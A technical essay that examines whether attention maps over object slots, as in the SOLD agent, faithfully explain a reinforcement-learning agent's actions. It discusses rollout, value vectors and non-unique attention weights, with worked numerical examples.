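# Attention over Object Slots as an Explanation of Model-Based Agents' Decisions

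## Slots, model-based agents and what makes an explanation faithful

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called the agent, to choose actions that maximise its reward over time. A model-based agent also learns a world model, a network that predicts future states and rewards from past states and actions. The agent can then practise on these predictions and needs fewer trials with a real robot. Most world models compress each camera image into a single description of the whole scene. Object-centric agents instead divide the image into slots, a fixed number of vectors that ideally represent one object each.

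Some of these agents choose their actions with a transformer, a type of neural network that gives every slot a numerical weight known as attention. Each slot corresponds to a region of the image, so researchers can colour the regions by weight to show which objects receive the most attention. *SOLD* (Mosbach, Ewertz and colleagues, 2024) presents such pictures as insight into how the agent decides, and *Object-Centric World Models for Causality-Aware Reinforcement Learning* (Nishimoto and Matsubara, 2026) describes its own as human-interpretable. It is less clear that the weights reflect what the decision depends on, and inspecting the pictures more closely cannot settle this.

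### One image through the agent

Suppose a robot arm at a table must reach for a red block that sits near a green ball, and a camera takes one image of the scene. SOLD (Slot-Attention for Object-centric Latent Dynamics), an agent for similar tasks, would process the image as follows.

A convolutional network first turns the image into a grid of feature vectors, one for each location. An encoder called SAVi (Slot Attention for Video) then gathers these features into 2 to 10 slots, depending on the task, each with 128 numbers. SAVi refines the slots three times on the first frame and once on each later frame, since the previous frame's slots are already a good starting point. *Slot-MPC* (2026), which presents a newer agent, keeps the same encoder and schedule.

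SAVi is trained without object labels. A decoder turns each slot into a partial image and a mask that gives the slot's weight at each pixel. Training reduces the difference between the combined image and the original frame. Researchers colour in these masks to draw an attention map.

The world model then predicts the slots of the next frame from the slots and actions up to the present. Mosbach and colleagues train it to minimize both the distance between the predicted slots and those the encoder extracts from the real next frame, and the distance between the image decoded from the predicted slots and the real next image. Another network predicts the reward.

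The actor network chooses the agent's actions. In SOLD, it outputs the mean and spread of a normal distribution, from which the agent draws a command of four numbers, three for the direction of the gripper and one for opening or closing it. The critic estimates the expected return, which is the total of future rewards, with later ones counting for less. Both learn on imagined trajectories, which are sequences of future states that the world model produces. The actor picks an action, the world model predicts the slots that would follow, and this repeats for 15 steps. The critic's estimate accounts for the rewards after those steps.

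To move the arm, SOLD needs only the encoder and the actor. The world model helps train the actor, but its predictions are not used to compute the action. Agents that plan, by contrast, run their world model before they move. SOLD's critic is not used to compute the action either, so an attention map drawn from it concerns an estimate of future reward, not the choice of an action.

### How slots compete for the image

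The step that fills the slots comes from Locatello, Weissenborn and colleagues (2020), in *Object-Centric Learning with Slot Attention*, and *Object-Centric World Models Meet Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026) still lists it as a central component of many object-centric methods. Let $x_1,\dots,x_N$ be the feature vectors of the image locations and $s_1,\dots,s_K$ the slots. Slot Attention computes a matching score for every pair and turns the scores into weights:

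$$M_{i,j}=\frac{k(x_i)\cdot q(s_j)}{\sqrt{D}},\qquad \mathrm{attn}_{i,j}=\frac{e^{M_{i,j}}}{\sum_{l=1}^{K}e^{M_{i,l}}}$$

Here $k$ and $q$ are learned linear maps into a common space of dimension $D$. The sum in the denominator runs over the slots, so the weights of all the slots add up to one at every location. A slot can therefore gain weight at a location only if other slots lose weight there.

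Suppose, for example, that there are only two slots, and their scores for one location on the red block are 2 and 0. The first slot gets a weight of 0.88 and the second 0.12. If the second slot's score rises to 2, each gets 0.50. The first slot's weight falls even though it matches the location as well as before.

If each slot's attention weights summed to one over the image locations, two slots could both attend to the red block while no slot covered the ball. Locatello and colleagues point out that normalizing over the slots instead prevents the mechanism from ignoring parts of the input. The world model in *StarWM* (2026) applies an independent softmax for each query, so its queries do not compete in this way. It is not designed to divide the whole scene into objects.

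The weights then determine what each slot collects:

$$W_{i,j}=\frac{\mathrm{attn}_{i,j}}{\sum_{l=1}^{N}\mathrm{attn}_{l,j}},\qquad u_j=\sum_{i=1}^{N}W_{i,j}\,v(x_i)$$

with $v$ another learned linear map. The second division makes $u_j$ an average over locations, so that a slot with a large region does not receive a larger update merely because of its size. A small recurrent network combines $u_j$ with the old content of the slot, and the whole procedure repeats, three times in the original experiments. *When Slots Compete* (2026) likens it to a learned form of soft k-means clustering, in which points choose among cluster centres, the centres move towards their points, and the points choose again. The images in Locatello and colleagues' paper show this happening: after the first round a slot may still cover parts of several objects, and by the second round the slots have begun to specialise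 on single ones.

Slots specialise because doing so helps with whatever task supplies the training signal, here image reconstruction. The formula itself includes no concept of an object or a reward. Locatello and colleagues recommended using the attention masks to check how the slots divide the input. They were more careful about whether the coefficients explain the network's overall predictions, writing that "more work is required".

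### How the actor reads the slots

Transformers use a different form of attention, which Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, set out for machine translation. A transformer works on a set of vectors, its tokens. From each token it computes a query, a key and a value vector by means of learned matrices. The query of one token, compared with the keys of the others, determines the weights, and the output is the weighted sum of the value vectors:

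$$\mathrm{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

where $d_k$ is the length of a key. The softmax runs over the tokens that supply the keys, so the weights that belong to one query add up to one.

Take three slots as the tokens to read from: the red block, the gripper and the green ball. Let keys have four entries, so that $\sqrt{d_k}=2$, and let the dot products of some query with the three keys be 4, 2 and 0. Division by 2 gives 2, 1 and 0, and the softmax turns these into weights of 0.67 for the block, 0.24 for the gripper and 0.09 for the ball. If the value vectors are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), the output is

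$$0.67\,(1,0)+0.24\,(0,1)+0.09\,(1,1)=(0.76,\ 0.33).$$

An attention map of this computation would show the block as bright, the gripper as dim and the ball as nearly dark. It would leave out the value vectors, although the output depends on them as much as on the weights.

An actor has to turn an unordered set of slots into one action. SOLD does this with an output token, an extra token that represents no part of the image and whose starting values are learned. The output token passes through the transformer with the slots and collects information from them in each layer, and a small network computes the action from its final state. Nishimoto and Matsubara's policy and value networks also use an output token. The maps display the readout weights, which are the attention weights from the output token, as the query, to the slots.

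The three-slot example also simplifies SOLD's actor, which has four layers with eight attention heads each. The heads in a layer are attention operations that run in parallel, each with its own matrices. One output token therefore has 32 sets of readout weights, which must be condensed to show them in a single picture.

### Three places where attention occurs

A slot-based agent thus uses attention in its encoder, world model, actor and critic, and a researcher could draw a heat map from any of them.

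| Where | Queries come from | Keys and values come from | Weights add up to one over | What the weights govern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder | slots | image locations | the slots, for each location | what each slot contains |
| World model | slots | slots of the same or earlier frames | the tokens that supply the keys | how the predicted future of one object draws on the others |
| Actor or critic | output token | slots | the tokens that supply the keys | how much of each slot's value vector enters the action or the estimated return |

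If an encoder map highlights the red block for one slot, that slot has gathered features from the block. The map would look the same if the agent ignored red blocks. In its world model, SOLD separates attention over time, where a slot attends to its own past, from relational attention, where slots in the same frame attend to each other. A large weight between the gripper and the block in this model is used to predict movement. Only the readout weights directly connect the slots to the decision, and researchers usually offer these weights as an explanation of it.

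The division is less clean inside the networks than in the table. SAVi uses its own small transformer to carry the slots from frame to frame, and within the actor the slots attend to one another before the last layer reads them. The block's token may therefore already hold information about the gripper or the ball when the output token attends to it, so the attention weight on that token may partly reflect those objects as well as the block.

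### Faithful and plausible explanations

The terms for this problem come from research on language models. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation plausible to the degree that it convinces people, and faithful to the degree that it accurately reflects the model's reasoning process. When the decision is about an action, faithfulness can be tested, because a faithful map marks the slots on which the action depends. An explanation can have either property without the other; for example, a faithful map of a badly trained agent may look absurd.

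Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge faithfulness by inspection, because anyone who already knew how the model worked would not need the explanation. Much of the practice with attention maps ignores this. Asking annotators to mark the objects that ought to matter does not help either, since their answers describe a sensible agent, which may not be the one under study. Jacovi and Goldberg also require proof when designers call a model inherently interpretable, and they cite attention as an example.

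Jacovi and Goldberg treat a heat map as a testable claim about which parts of the input are more relevant than others. Removing the parts that the map ranks highest should change the decision, while removing the lowest-ranked parts should not. This test assumes that the parts of the input contribute independently of one another, an assumption that Jacovi and Goldberg report without endorsing. Slot-based agents often face tasks where it looks doubtful. In some of SOLD's tasks, the arm must find the one object whose colour differs from all the rest. No agent can identify that object without information about the others, even though a map that highlights only that object would satisfy most viewers.

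Jacovi and Goldberg's last recommendation is to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree. Every explanation simplifies, so a determined critic will always find some input on which it fails, and they expect that a strictly faithful explanation will probably never be found. They propose asking whether an explanation is faithful enough to be useful for a given model and task, or for a given range of inputs. That seems the right standard for readout weights too.

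### Why the difference matters

In the example of the arm and the red block, the explanation can look right even if the actor relies on the block's shadow. The arm reaches out and the map highlights the block. But if the lamp hung in the same place throughout training, the shadow revealed the block's position about as well as the block did, and the reward did not favor using one over the other. The actor may then have learned to compute its movement from the shadow. With block and shadow in one slot, the readout weight would be just as large and the map just as convincing. The error would become apparent only when someone moved the lamp and the gripper reached for an empty part of the table.

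Although the example is invented, its elements appear in published work. Mosbach and colleagues observed that SOLD's encoder put objects and their shadows into the same slot on two control tasks, Cartpole-Balance and Finger-Spin, but they did not examine whether the actor used the shadows. *What Matters, When?* (2026) describes robot policies learned by imitation as vulnerable to spurious correlations between what the camera shows and what the robot should do.

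In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) studied agents that had learned the video game Pong from pixels. These agents had no slots, and the researchers used importance maps, not attention weights. The maps highlighted the agent's paddle, the ball and the opponent's paddle, which are the objects a person would watch. The opponent follows the ball with a short delay, however, and their vertical positions correlate above 99%. When the researchers made the opponent invisible but left it playing, the agents' scores fell to the level of random play, even though the ball was still visible. Some of the fall may come from the unfamiliar look of the screen. Still, because the maps highlighted all three objects, nobody could have told from them that the agents could not manage with the ball alone.

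What a person does next depends on the explanation. An engineer with only the importance map would have found nothing to fix, but Delfosse and colleagues had also built agents whose policy is a readable decision tree. In the tree they could see that the policy compared the agent's paddle with the opponent's instead of with the ball. They removed the opponent from the inputs, and the resulting agents could play both versions of the game. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports a smaller repair, in which the researchers edited a policy written as a program, replacing the opponent's vertical position with the ball's, and did not retrain it.

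A developer can also make the opposite mistake, seeing a distractor highlighted in the attention map and spending weeks training the agent to ignore an object that never affected its actions. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who receives a prediction of whether a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes for the model's reasoning. They suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case there. An auditor who approves a robot for rooms with different lamps because its map shows the right object is in a similar position.

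Even evidence that explanations help users would not show that the explanations are faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users would learn when to trust the model and do better at their task, even though the highlights had no bearing on any prediction.

Attention maps are still commonly used for robots. *Distilling Touch into Vision-Only Policies for Contact-Rich Manipulation* (2026) presents them, for policies without slots, as "qualitative evidence" of where the policies attend. Read literally, this claim is only about where the attention weights fall, but a reader who wants to know why the robot moved will easily mistake it for an explanation of the movement.

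## Inspecting the attention maps of SOLD

In the first version of the SOLD paper, from October 2024, Mosbach and colleagues listed three contributions, none of them about attention. They mentioned interpretable attention patterns only in the results and conclusion. In the version presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in 2025, they listed the patterns as a separate contribution, "providing insights into the decision-making process of behavior models". The main example in both versions is a single episode in which the robot arm pushes a green cube onto a red marker.

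### The Slot Aggregation Transformer

SOLD's actor uses a transformer, the Slot Aggregation Transformer, that receives the slots of every frame up to the present. The critic and the reward predictor use the same design. Each time step also adds one output token and four register tokens, all of which are learned and represent no part of the image. In a frame of the pushing task that Mosbach and colleagues break down into slots, SAVi assigns one slot to the background, one to the robot, one to the marker and four to blocks, and leaves one empty. With these eight slots, each step has 13 tokens. After 22 frames, the current output token can attend to 176 slot tokens, and if it spread its attention evenly over them, each would get about 0.6%.

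The transformer is causal, so a token can attend only to tokens from its own time step or earlier ones. Mosbach and colleagues also bar tokens from attending to the output and register tokens of earlier steps. The actor's information about the past can therefore reach the current output token only through slots. This design is sensible for explaining decisions in terms of objects.

Register tokens come from vision transformers, which divide an image into patches rather than objects. *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (2023) added them to these networks and used four in most of its experiments, as SOLD does. *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (2026) describes them as placeholders for internal computation that the network would otherwise do in redundant patches, leaving artifacts in its feature maps. Mosbach and colleagues expect the registers to take over intermediate computations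 from the output token and help the module focus on relevant slots. But registers may mainly hold large activations, as *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) suggests, having found that a single constructed token closely approximated the combined effect of four trained registers on the other tokens (a cosine similarity of 0.834). Either way, some of SOLD's attention can go to registers, which can't be shown in a picture of the scene.

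The transformer also needs to know how old each slot is. For this SOLD uses ALiBi (Attention with Linear Biases), a method from *Train Short, Test Long* (2021) that lowers an attention score in proportion to the distance between query and key:

$$\text{score}=\frac{q\cdot k}{\sqrt{d_k}}-m_h\,\Delta$$

Here $\Delta$ is the distance and $m_h$ is a slope that differs from head to head. If the distance counts time steps and a head has a slope of 0.1, the penalty subtracts 1.5 from the score of a slot from 15 steps ago. That slot then receives only $e^{-1.5}\approx 0.22$ times the weight of a current slot that matches the query equally well. With a slope of 0.5, the factor falls below 0.001. An old slot can still receive a large weight, but only if it matches the query well enough to offset the penalty.

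### From attention weights to a picture

Mosbach and colleagues condense the output token's 32 sets of readout weights using attention rollout, a method Abnar and Zuidema (2020) introduced for language models in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*. Because tokens mix as they pass through the layers, the method is designed to trace the weights back to the original inputs.

Let $W^{(l)}$ be the attention matrix of layer $l$, with one row for each token that attends and one column for each token it attends to. Abnar and Zuidema average this matrix over the heads. A transformer layer adds its result to what the token already held, so they mix the matrix with the identity matrix $I$ in equal parts and then multiply the layers together:

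$$A^{(l)}=\tfrac12 W^{(l)}+\tfrac12 I,\qquad \tilde A^{(1)}=A^{(1)},\qquad \tilde A^{(l)}=A^{(l)}\tilde A^{(l-1)}$$

The output token's row of the final product gives its rollout weights.

A small example has two layers and four tokens, in this order: output token, register, green cube, distractor. Let the attention in the first layer be

$$W^{(1)}=\begin{pmatrix}0&0.2&0.6&0.2\\0&0.2&0.4&0.4\\0&0&0.8&0.2\\0&0&0.6&0.4\end{pmatrix}$$

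and let the output token's attention in the second layer be (0, 0.2, 0.2, 0.6). The last layer taken alone would make the distractor three times as bright as the cube. Mixing with the identity turns the output token's second-layer row into (0.5, 0.1, 0.1, 0.3) and the first layer into

$$A^{(1)}=\begin{pmatrix}0.5&0.1&0.3&0.1\\0&0.6&0.2&0.2\\0&0&0.9&0.1\\0&0&0.3&0.7\end{pmatrix}$$

The cube's rollout weight adds up every route from the cube to the output token:

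$$0.5\cdot0.3+0.1\cdot0.2+0.1\cdot0.9+0.3\cdot0.3=0.35$$

The last term is the cube's contribution through the distractor's token, which had picked up information about the cube in the first layer. The same sum gives 0.29 for the distractor, 0.11 for the register and 0.25 for the output token itself. The cube now scores higher than the distractor, although the last layer gave more weight to the distractor.

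Mosbach and colleagues show normalized attention over the slot tokens. If they normalize by dropping the other tokens and rescaling the slot weights to add up to one, the cube's rollout weight of 0.35 becomes 0.35/0.64 = 0.55 and the distractor's 0.29 becomes 0.45. The image then shows the slots' relative shares but not how much the output token drew from the slots in total, so rollout weights of 0.035 and 0.029 would produce the same image.

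To draw the map, they multiply each slot's weight by its decoder mask. The brightness of pixel $p$ in frame $t$ is then

$$b_t(p)=\sum_j w_{t,j}\,m_{t,j}(p)$$

where $w_{t,j}$ is the weight of slot $j$ in that frame and $m_{t,j}(p)$ its mask at the pixel. They show the result twice for each frame, once laid over the reconstructed image and once as a colour map of its own.

Because this last step multiplies each slot's attention weight by its mask, attention to a slot with a nearly empty mask doesn't show up in the map. When the cube covers the red marker, for example, the marker's mask should be nearly empty, but its slot may still hold the marker's position and the actor may still attend to it. If the marker lights up only in old frames, a viewer cannot tell whether the actor also attends to its slot in recent ones. Attention to slots that SAVi left unused is hidden in the same way.

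### How far rollout can be trusted

Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout on a six-layer transformer that predicts whether the next verb in a sentence is singular or plural. They replaced words with a placeholder, one at a time, and measured how much the predicted probability of the correct answer changed. They then compared the ranking of words by this change with the ranking by attention. Over 2,000 sentences, the average rank correlation was 0.29 for raw attention in the last layer and 0.71 for rollout (with a standard deviation of 0.24 across sentences). This supports the choice of rollout over the last layer's weights.

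The improvement did not carry over well to DistilBERT, a small pretrained language model that Abnar and Zuidema used to classify the sentiment of sentences. They compared attention with input gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to small changes in each word. Rollout's correlation with the gradients was only 0.13, against 0.09 for raw attention, whereas the figures on the verb task had been 0.54 and 0.46. The agreement between rollout and other measures of importance therefore has to be checked for each model, and Mosbach and colleagues report no such check for SOLD.

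Causal transformers pose a further problem for rollout. Abnar and Zuidema worked without a causal mask, and they warned that with one, rollout would be biased towards the earliest tokens, because every later token can attend to them. They advised correcting for this first. The bias appears even in a minimal example with three frames, one slot per frame and two layers, where every token spreads its attention evenly over all the slots it may attend to. The output token's normalized rollout weights are 0.43 for the oldest slot, 0.31 for the middle one and 0.26 for the newest, although no token prefers older slots. SOLD's transformer is causal, and Mosbach and colleagues mention no correction. ALiBi favours recent tokens, which counteracts this bias, so the net bias of their maps is hard to guess.

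Averaging over heads can also hide a large weight in a single head. If one head gives the old marker a weight of 0.8 and the other seven give it zero, the average is 0.1. This is plausible with ALiBi, since only the heads with gentle slopes can easily attend to much earlier time steps.

### What the maps show

The pushing task is called Push-Specific. The arm has to slide the green cube to the place marked by the red sphere, with up to four distractors of other colours on the table. The reward at each step is

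$$r=0.9\,e^{-20\,\lVert p_c-p_t\rVert}+0.1\,e^{-10\,\lVert p_e-p_c\rVert}$$

where $p_c$, $p_t$ and $p_e$ are the positions of the cube, the goal and the end of the arm. The episode counts as a success if the cube lies within 5 cm of the goal at the last step. The distractors do not appear in the formula, although they could still matter by getting in the way.

The published excerpt shows how the actor's output token at step 21 attends to the slots from steps 2 to 6 and 17 to 21. Most of the attention goes to the robot and the green cube, and the distractors receive little in any frame. Recent frames receive more attention overall, as expected from ALiBi, but the red marker stands out in the last frame where it was visible, 15 steps before the decision.

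Mosbach and colleagues add a second example in the appendix, from Pick-Specific, where the arm has to lift the block. The actor attends most to the gripper and the target block in the current frame. The red sphere is mostly hidden by then, and they interpret the attention to earlier frames as the actor recovering the sphere's position.

On the four odd-one-out tasks, called Distinct, SOLD succeeded in 74.6% of episodes on average, compared with 33.1% for DreamerV3, a leading model-based agent that compresses the whole scene into one description. A version of SOLD without slots succeeded in 6.9%, even with five times as many parameters. The slots clearly help with comparing objects, but these success rates do not show whether the attention map explains the agent's decisions.

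The maps also come from tasks where SOLD does not stand out. DreamerV3 did better on both Push-Specific (97.1% against SOLD's 82.8%) and Pick-Specific (96.7% against 85.8%). Mosbach and colleagues present the pushing example as a demonstration that SOLD's better relational reasoning goes together with a focus on relevant objects, but they class Push-Specific among the tasks that mainly require control of the robot.

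### The best case for the maps

The attention on the red marker is more meaningful than a map that merely looks sensible, because the actor was trained without labels for which slots mattered. It learned from imagined trajectories and predicted rewards, and nothing at the start of training favoured the marker over a blue block. ALiBi also lowers the marker's attention scores, since by step 21 its slot carries a penalty for 15 steps of distance.

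The marker is bright in the attention map, while the distractors in the same frame are dim. All these slots are equally old, so they carry the same ALiBi penalty and get the same advantage from the causal mask, which favours old slots in rollout. Neither effect can explain the contrast, so it has to come from what the slots contain. This is good evidence that the actor's attention distinguishes the marker from the distractors.

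A defender could add that training changes the queries and keys only to the extent that attention affects the actor's output. If attention to the marker had never affected the action, training would probably not have taught the model to single it out. Attending to the marker also makes sense for this task, because the agent needs to know where to push the cube.

I find this a persuasive argument that the marker mattered at some point, but a weaker explanation of the action at step 21.

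### What the maps leave open

The marker's position matters most while the arm is still pushing the cube, since it determines the direction of the push. A learned tendency to attend to the marker could easily persist after that, because the same weight matrices compute the queries and keys at every time step. By step 21 the cube covers the marker, and the arm has little left to do but leave it there. Mosbach and colleagues write on their project page that the actor attends to the old frame to retrieve the goal position and infer that the cube is correctly placed. The same map would also be compatible with an actor that responds to the absence of visible red, or to the cube having stopped moving, and whose attention to the old marker is left over from the push.

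The map highlights the arm, the cube and the marker, the same objects that a person who knows the reward formula would pick out. This match makes the map plausible. Testing whether it is faithful would require changing the old marker's slot and checking whether the arm moves differently. Neither the ICML paper nor the project page reports a removal test or any other quantitative test of attention. Rollout also leaves out parts of the network that affect the action, such as the value vectors.

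Even without interventions, simple comparisons would have made the maps more informative, such as comparing them with maps from an actor with random weights. In *Interior interpretability with attention rollout*, Biccari, Huang and Zuazua (2026) made this comparison for transformers that predict a person's age from metabolic measurements, and found that trained and untrained networks had different rollout profiles. They did not establish that the variables with the highest rollout scores mattered for the prediction, and present rollout as a diagnostic of how attention spreads, not as a faithful attribution.

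Their work suggests a second comparison, between the output token's map and the maps of other tokens. Biccari and colleagues measure how much the rows of a rollout matrix differ with the Dobrushin coefficient:

$$\kappa=\tfrac12\max_{i,k}\sum_j\lvert \tilde A_{ij}-\tilde A_{kj}\rvert$$

It is 1 if at least one pair of tokens draws on entirely separate inputs, and 0 if all rows are identical. In their trained networks, the rows grew more alike with depth. If the same happened among the tokens of SOLD's current frame, the output token's map would look much like a distractor token's map and would show little that is specific to the action.

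It would also be worth inspecting the maps from failed episodes, which make up about 17% of SOLD's Push-Specific episodes. In one sentence where Abnar and Zuidema's network chose the wrong verb form, rollout gave a high weight to a noun that was not the verb's subject, which suggested a possible cause of the error. If SOLD's maps gave a high weight to a distractor whenever the arm pushed the wrong block, they would at least help an engineer form a hypothesis. The maps would be of little use for diagnosing successes or failures if they looked the same in both.

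The Distinct tasks would be the hardest to inspect visually. The slots can exchange information before the output token reads them, so attention to all the objects and attention to the target alone would both make sense, and a viewer would have no clear expectation to check the map against.

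## Why a large attention weight can have a small effect

In the pushing episode, SOLD's attention map highlights the robot, the green cube and the old red marker. The actor multiplies each slot's weight by a value vector, adds up the products and passes the sum through further layers to produce the arm's movement. Any of these steps can make a heavily weighted slot unimportant or a lightly weighted one decisive. Simple arithmetic with three slots is enough to show most of these problems, and researchers who defend attention as an explanation have replied to several of them.

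### Value vectors

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, wrote the output of one attention head as a sum with one term per token:

$$y=\sum_j a_j\,f(x_j),\qquad f(x)=(xW^V+b^V)\,W^O$$

$a_j$ is the attention weight of token $j$, and $f(x_j)$ is the token's value vector after multiplication by the head's output matrix $W^O$. An attention map shows only $a_j$. If $f(x_j)$ is close to zero, the token adds almost nothing to the head's output, even if $a_j$ is large.

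Suppose an actor has a single attention head that reads three slots, and each value is one number, so the output could be a sideways movement of the arm. The block has a weight of 0.7 and a value of 0.1, the gripper has a weight of 0.2 and a value of 1.0, and the ball has a weight of 0.1 and a value of −2.0. The output is the weighted sum, 0.07 + 0.20 − 0.20 = 0.07. We can measure how much each slot matters by removing it and rescaling the other two weights so that they add up to one.

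| Slot | Weight | Value | Weight × value | Output without the slot | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.07 | 0 | −0.07 |
| Gripper | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.20 | −0.1625 | −0.2325 |
| Ball | 0.1 | −2.0 | −0.20 | 0.30 | +0.23 |

The block would be by far the brightest object on the map, yet removing it changes the output least. The contributions of the gripper and the ball cancel while both are present, but removing either one changes the output more than three times as much as removing the block. The rescaling does not cause this difference, since setting a slot's value to zero without changing the weights changes the output by 0.07 for the block and by 0.20 for each of the others.

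For any number of slots, the change after removal and rescaling is

$$\Delta_j=\frac{a_j}{1-a_j}\,(y-v_j)$$

where $y$ is the original output and $v_j$ the value of the removed slot. A slot therefore matters to the extent that its value differs from the average the head has formed. The block's value of 0.1 is close to the output of 0.07, so the head loses little without it.

Because the output is a weighted average of the values, the change cannot exceed $a_j$ times the distance from $v_j$ to the farthest other value. This limit is 0.1 × 3 = 0.3 for the ball and 0.7 × 2.1 = 1.47 for the block. A small weight therefore limits a slot's effect through this head, but a large weight does not guarantee a large effect. On SOLD's map, the dimness of the distractors is better evidence that their effect is small than the brightness of the marker is that its effect is large, provided that the distractors'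 value vectors are not unusually far from the rest.

How much value vectors vary in length depends on the trained network. Kobayashi and colleagues measured this in BERT, a pretrained language model with 12 layers of 12 heads, on 992 text sequences from Wikipedia. Within a head, the length of $f(x)$ typically lay between 0.78 and 1.22 times its average, but in the most variable head it ranged from 0.96 to 12.66. BERT gives large weights to the separator, a special token that marks the end of a passage, although earlier research had found that changing these weights does not affect its predictions. Kobayashi and colleagues found that the separator's value vectors tend to be short where its weights are large, with a rank correlation of −0.69, so the two largely offset each other.

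These measurements also provide the best argument for relying on the weights. For ordinary words, the correlation between weight and vector length was only −0.06. If the value vectors of slots differed in length by about 22%, a slot with a weight of 0.7 would still contribute a much longer vector than one with a weight of 0.2. In the three-slot example, by contrast, one value is twenty times the size of another. However, length doesn't capture direction, and two vectors of equal length can push the arm in opposite directions.

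A head's attention weights must add up to one, so it cannot attend to nothing. Kobayashi and colleagues interpret the separator as a place where a head can put its attention when it has nothing to collect, often called an attention sink. In SOLD, a register or an empty slot could also be a sink. STICA, the agent of Nishimoto and Matsubara, always divides the image into five slots, and when only three objects are in view, the other two can end up representing the horizon. A version of the agent without causality scores attends to the horizon as well as to the objects. The horizon may well be distracting this version, but a head with nothing to collect could produce the same attention pattern.

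Kobayashi and colleagues propose measuring the length of $a_j f(x_j)$ instead of the weight. In a German-to-English translation system, this measure matched words to their translations more accurately than the weights did. In the three-slot example it gives 0.07, 0.20 and 0.20, which agrees well with the removals. The measure can still fail. If all three slots had a value of 5, the block would contribute 3.5 of the total, but removing it would change nothing, because the other two slots would supply the same value.

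### Different weights with the same output

In *On Identifiability in Transformers*, Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019) asked whether a head's output determines its weights. In the three-slot example it does not, because weights of 0.2, 0.55 and 0.25 also give 0.07, and with those weights the gripper would be the brightest object. The block's weight could be anything from 0 to 0.98 and the output would be the same, given suitable weights for the other two slots.

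The three weights must add up to one, and keeping the output the same adds a second constraint, so the weights can still change in one independent way. In general, a head that reads $n$ tokens with value vectors of length $d_v$ allows at least $n-d_v-1$ independent changes to its weights that leave the output the same. Softmax weights are never exactly zero, so any of these changes still gives valid weights if it is small enough.

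SOLD's actor uses eight heads and tokens of 256 numbers. If the heads divide the numbers equally, as is usual, each value vector has 32 numbers. With eight slots per frame, the output token attends to 133 tokens after 16 frames: 128 slots, the current frame's four registers and the output token itself. Each head's weights can therefore change in at least 133 − 32 − 1 = 100 independent ways without changing the head's output. The fourth frame is the first in which this calculation gives a positive number, with 37 tokens and at least four such changes.

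The argument does not apply to STICA. Its policy network reads only the current frame, as five slots and one output token. If its four heads divide the width equally, each head's value vectors have 64 numbers. With only six value vectors of that length, a head's output normally determines the weights uniquely. The exception would be two slots with the same value vector, which might happen if both held the horizon. Weight could then move from one to the other without changing the output.

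Many of SOLD's free changes may be just as harmless. Suppose nothing moved for 16 frames and the encoder gave each object the same slot every time. ALiBi alters the attention scores but not the value vectors, so in the first layer all 16 tokens of an object would have identical value vectors. Then 120 independent changes to the weights, 15 for each of the eight slots, would leave the output the same. Barring coincidences, these changes would only move weight between copies of the same object, so the map would highlight different frames but the same objects. Once objects move, some of the free changes can also shift weight from one object to another. The red marker does not move, so it may matter little that the actor attends to the last frame in which it was visible rather than the one before.

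Different attention weights can produce the same output, just as 3 + 4 and 5 + 2 both make 7, but someone who added 3 and 4 did not use 5 and 2. We therefore can't recover the weights from the output, but the weights the head used can still have an effect. In the three-slot example they do, because removing the gripper lowers the output by 0.23 under the original weights and by 1.14 under the alternative ones. An engineer who wants to know what the action depends on therefore needs to know which weights the head used.

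This point also counts against the proposed remedies. Brunner and colleagues subtract the part of the weights that has no effect on the output and call the remainder effective attention. In BERT, it is identical to ordinary attention for texts of fewer than 64 tokens and becomes less correlated with it as texts get longer. In the middle layers, effective attention no longer peaks on the separator, which fits the finding about the separator's value vectors. But effective attention can be negative and need not add up to one, so it would be hard to show as brightness. For the block, the gripper and the ball, it is 0.001, 0.014 and −0.028.

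Naim and Asher (2024), in *On Explaining with Attention Matrices*, modify the subtraction so that the weights still add up to one. They call the new weights efficient attention, and in the example these are 0.36, 0.43 and 0.20. They also claim to prove that efficient weights are never negative, but this is false. With values of 1, −1 and 0 and attention weights of 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05, the second efficient weight is −0.09. Their experiments on text are more persuasive. Replacing one set of efficient weights with another changed the model's predictions, as one would expect if attention plays a causal role.

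Both methods give the same result for the original and alternative weights, because the two sets produce the same output. They therefore discard the difference that determines what happens when the gripper disappears. Efficient attention also ranks the block above the ball, although the ball matters more, so making the weights unique does not make them a measure of influence.

### Which weights the network can produce

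The proof by Brunner and colleagues treats the attention weights as free to take any values. A real head computes them from queries and keys, so it may be unable to produce the alternative weights, as Bhardwaj, Majumder and colleagues (2021) point out in *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification*.

Before the softmax, an attention head multiplies its query matrix by its key matrix to get a table of scores, one for each pair of tokens. If the keys have 64 entries, at most 64 rows of this table can be linearly independent. Bhardwaj and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer to classify film reviews. For each of a set of reviews with 66 to 128 tokens, they constructed 1,000 alternative tables of attention weights that preserved the output. The head could not have produced any of these tables, because they all required more than 64 independent rows of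 scores.

This weakens the case for non-uniqueness but does not refute it. Bhardwaj and colleagues generated their alternatives at random, and the head may be able to produce some of the infinitely many others. They conclude that the weights of ordinary transformers are still prone to be non-unique. The limit also applies to the whole table, whereas SOLD's readout weights are only the output token's row. With suitable queries and keys, a head can produce any single row of positive weights.

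In a trained actor, however, the keys come from the slots in the image. If we hold the keys fixed and vary only the output token's query, we can change 32 numbers but must preserve 32 numbers in the output, so as a rule any small change to the query changes the output. The hundred free changes are therefore mostly ones that a differently trained head could have made with the same value vectors, not ones this head could make on this image. This is a good reason not to treat non-uniqueness as a strong objection to SOLD's maps.

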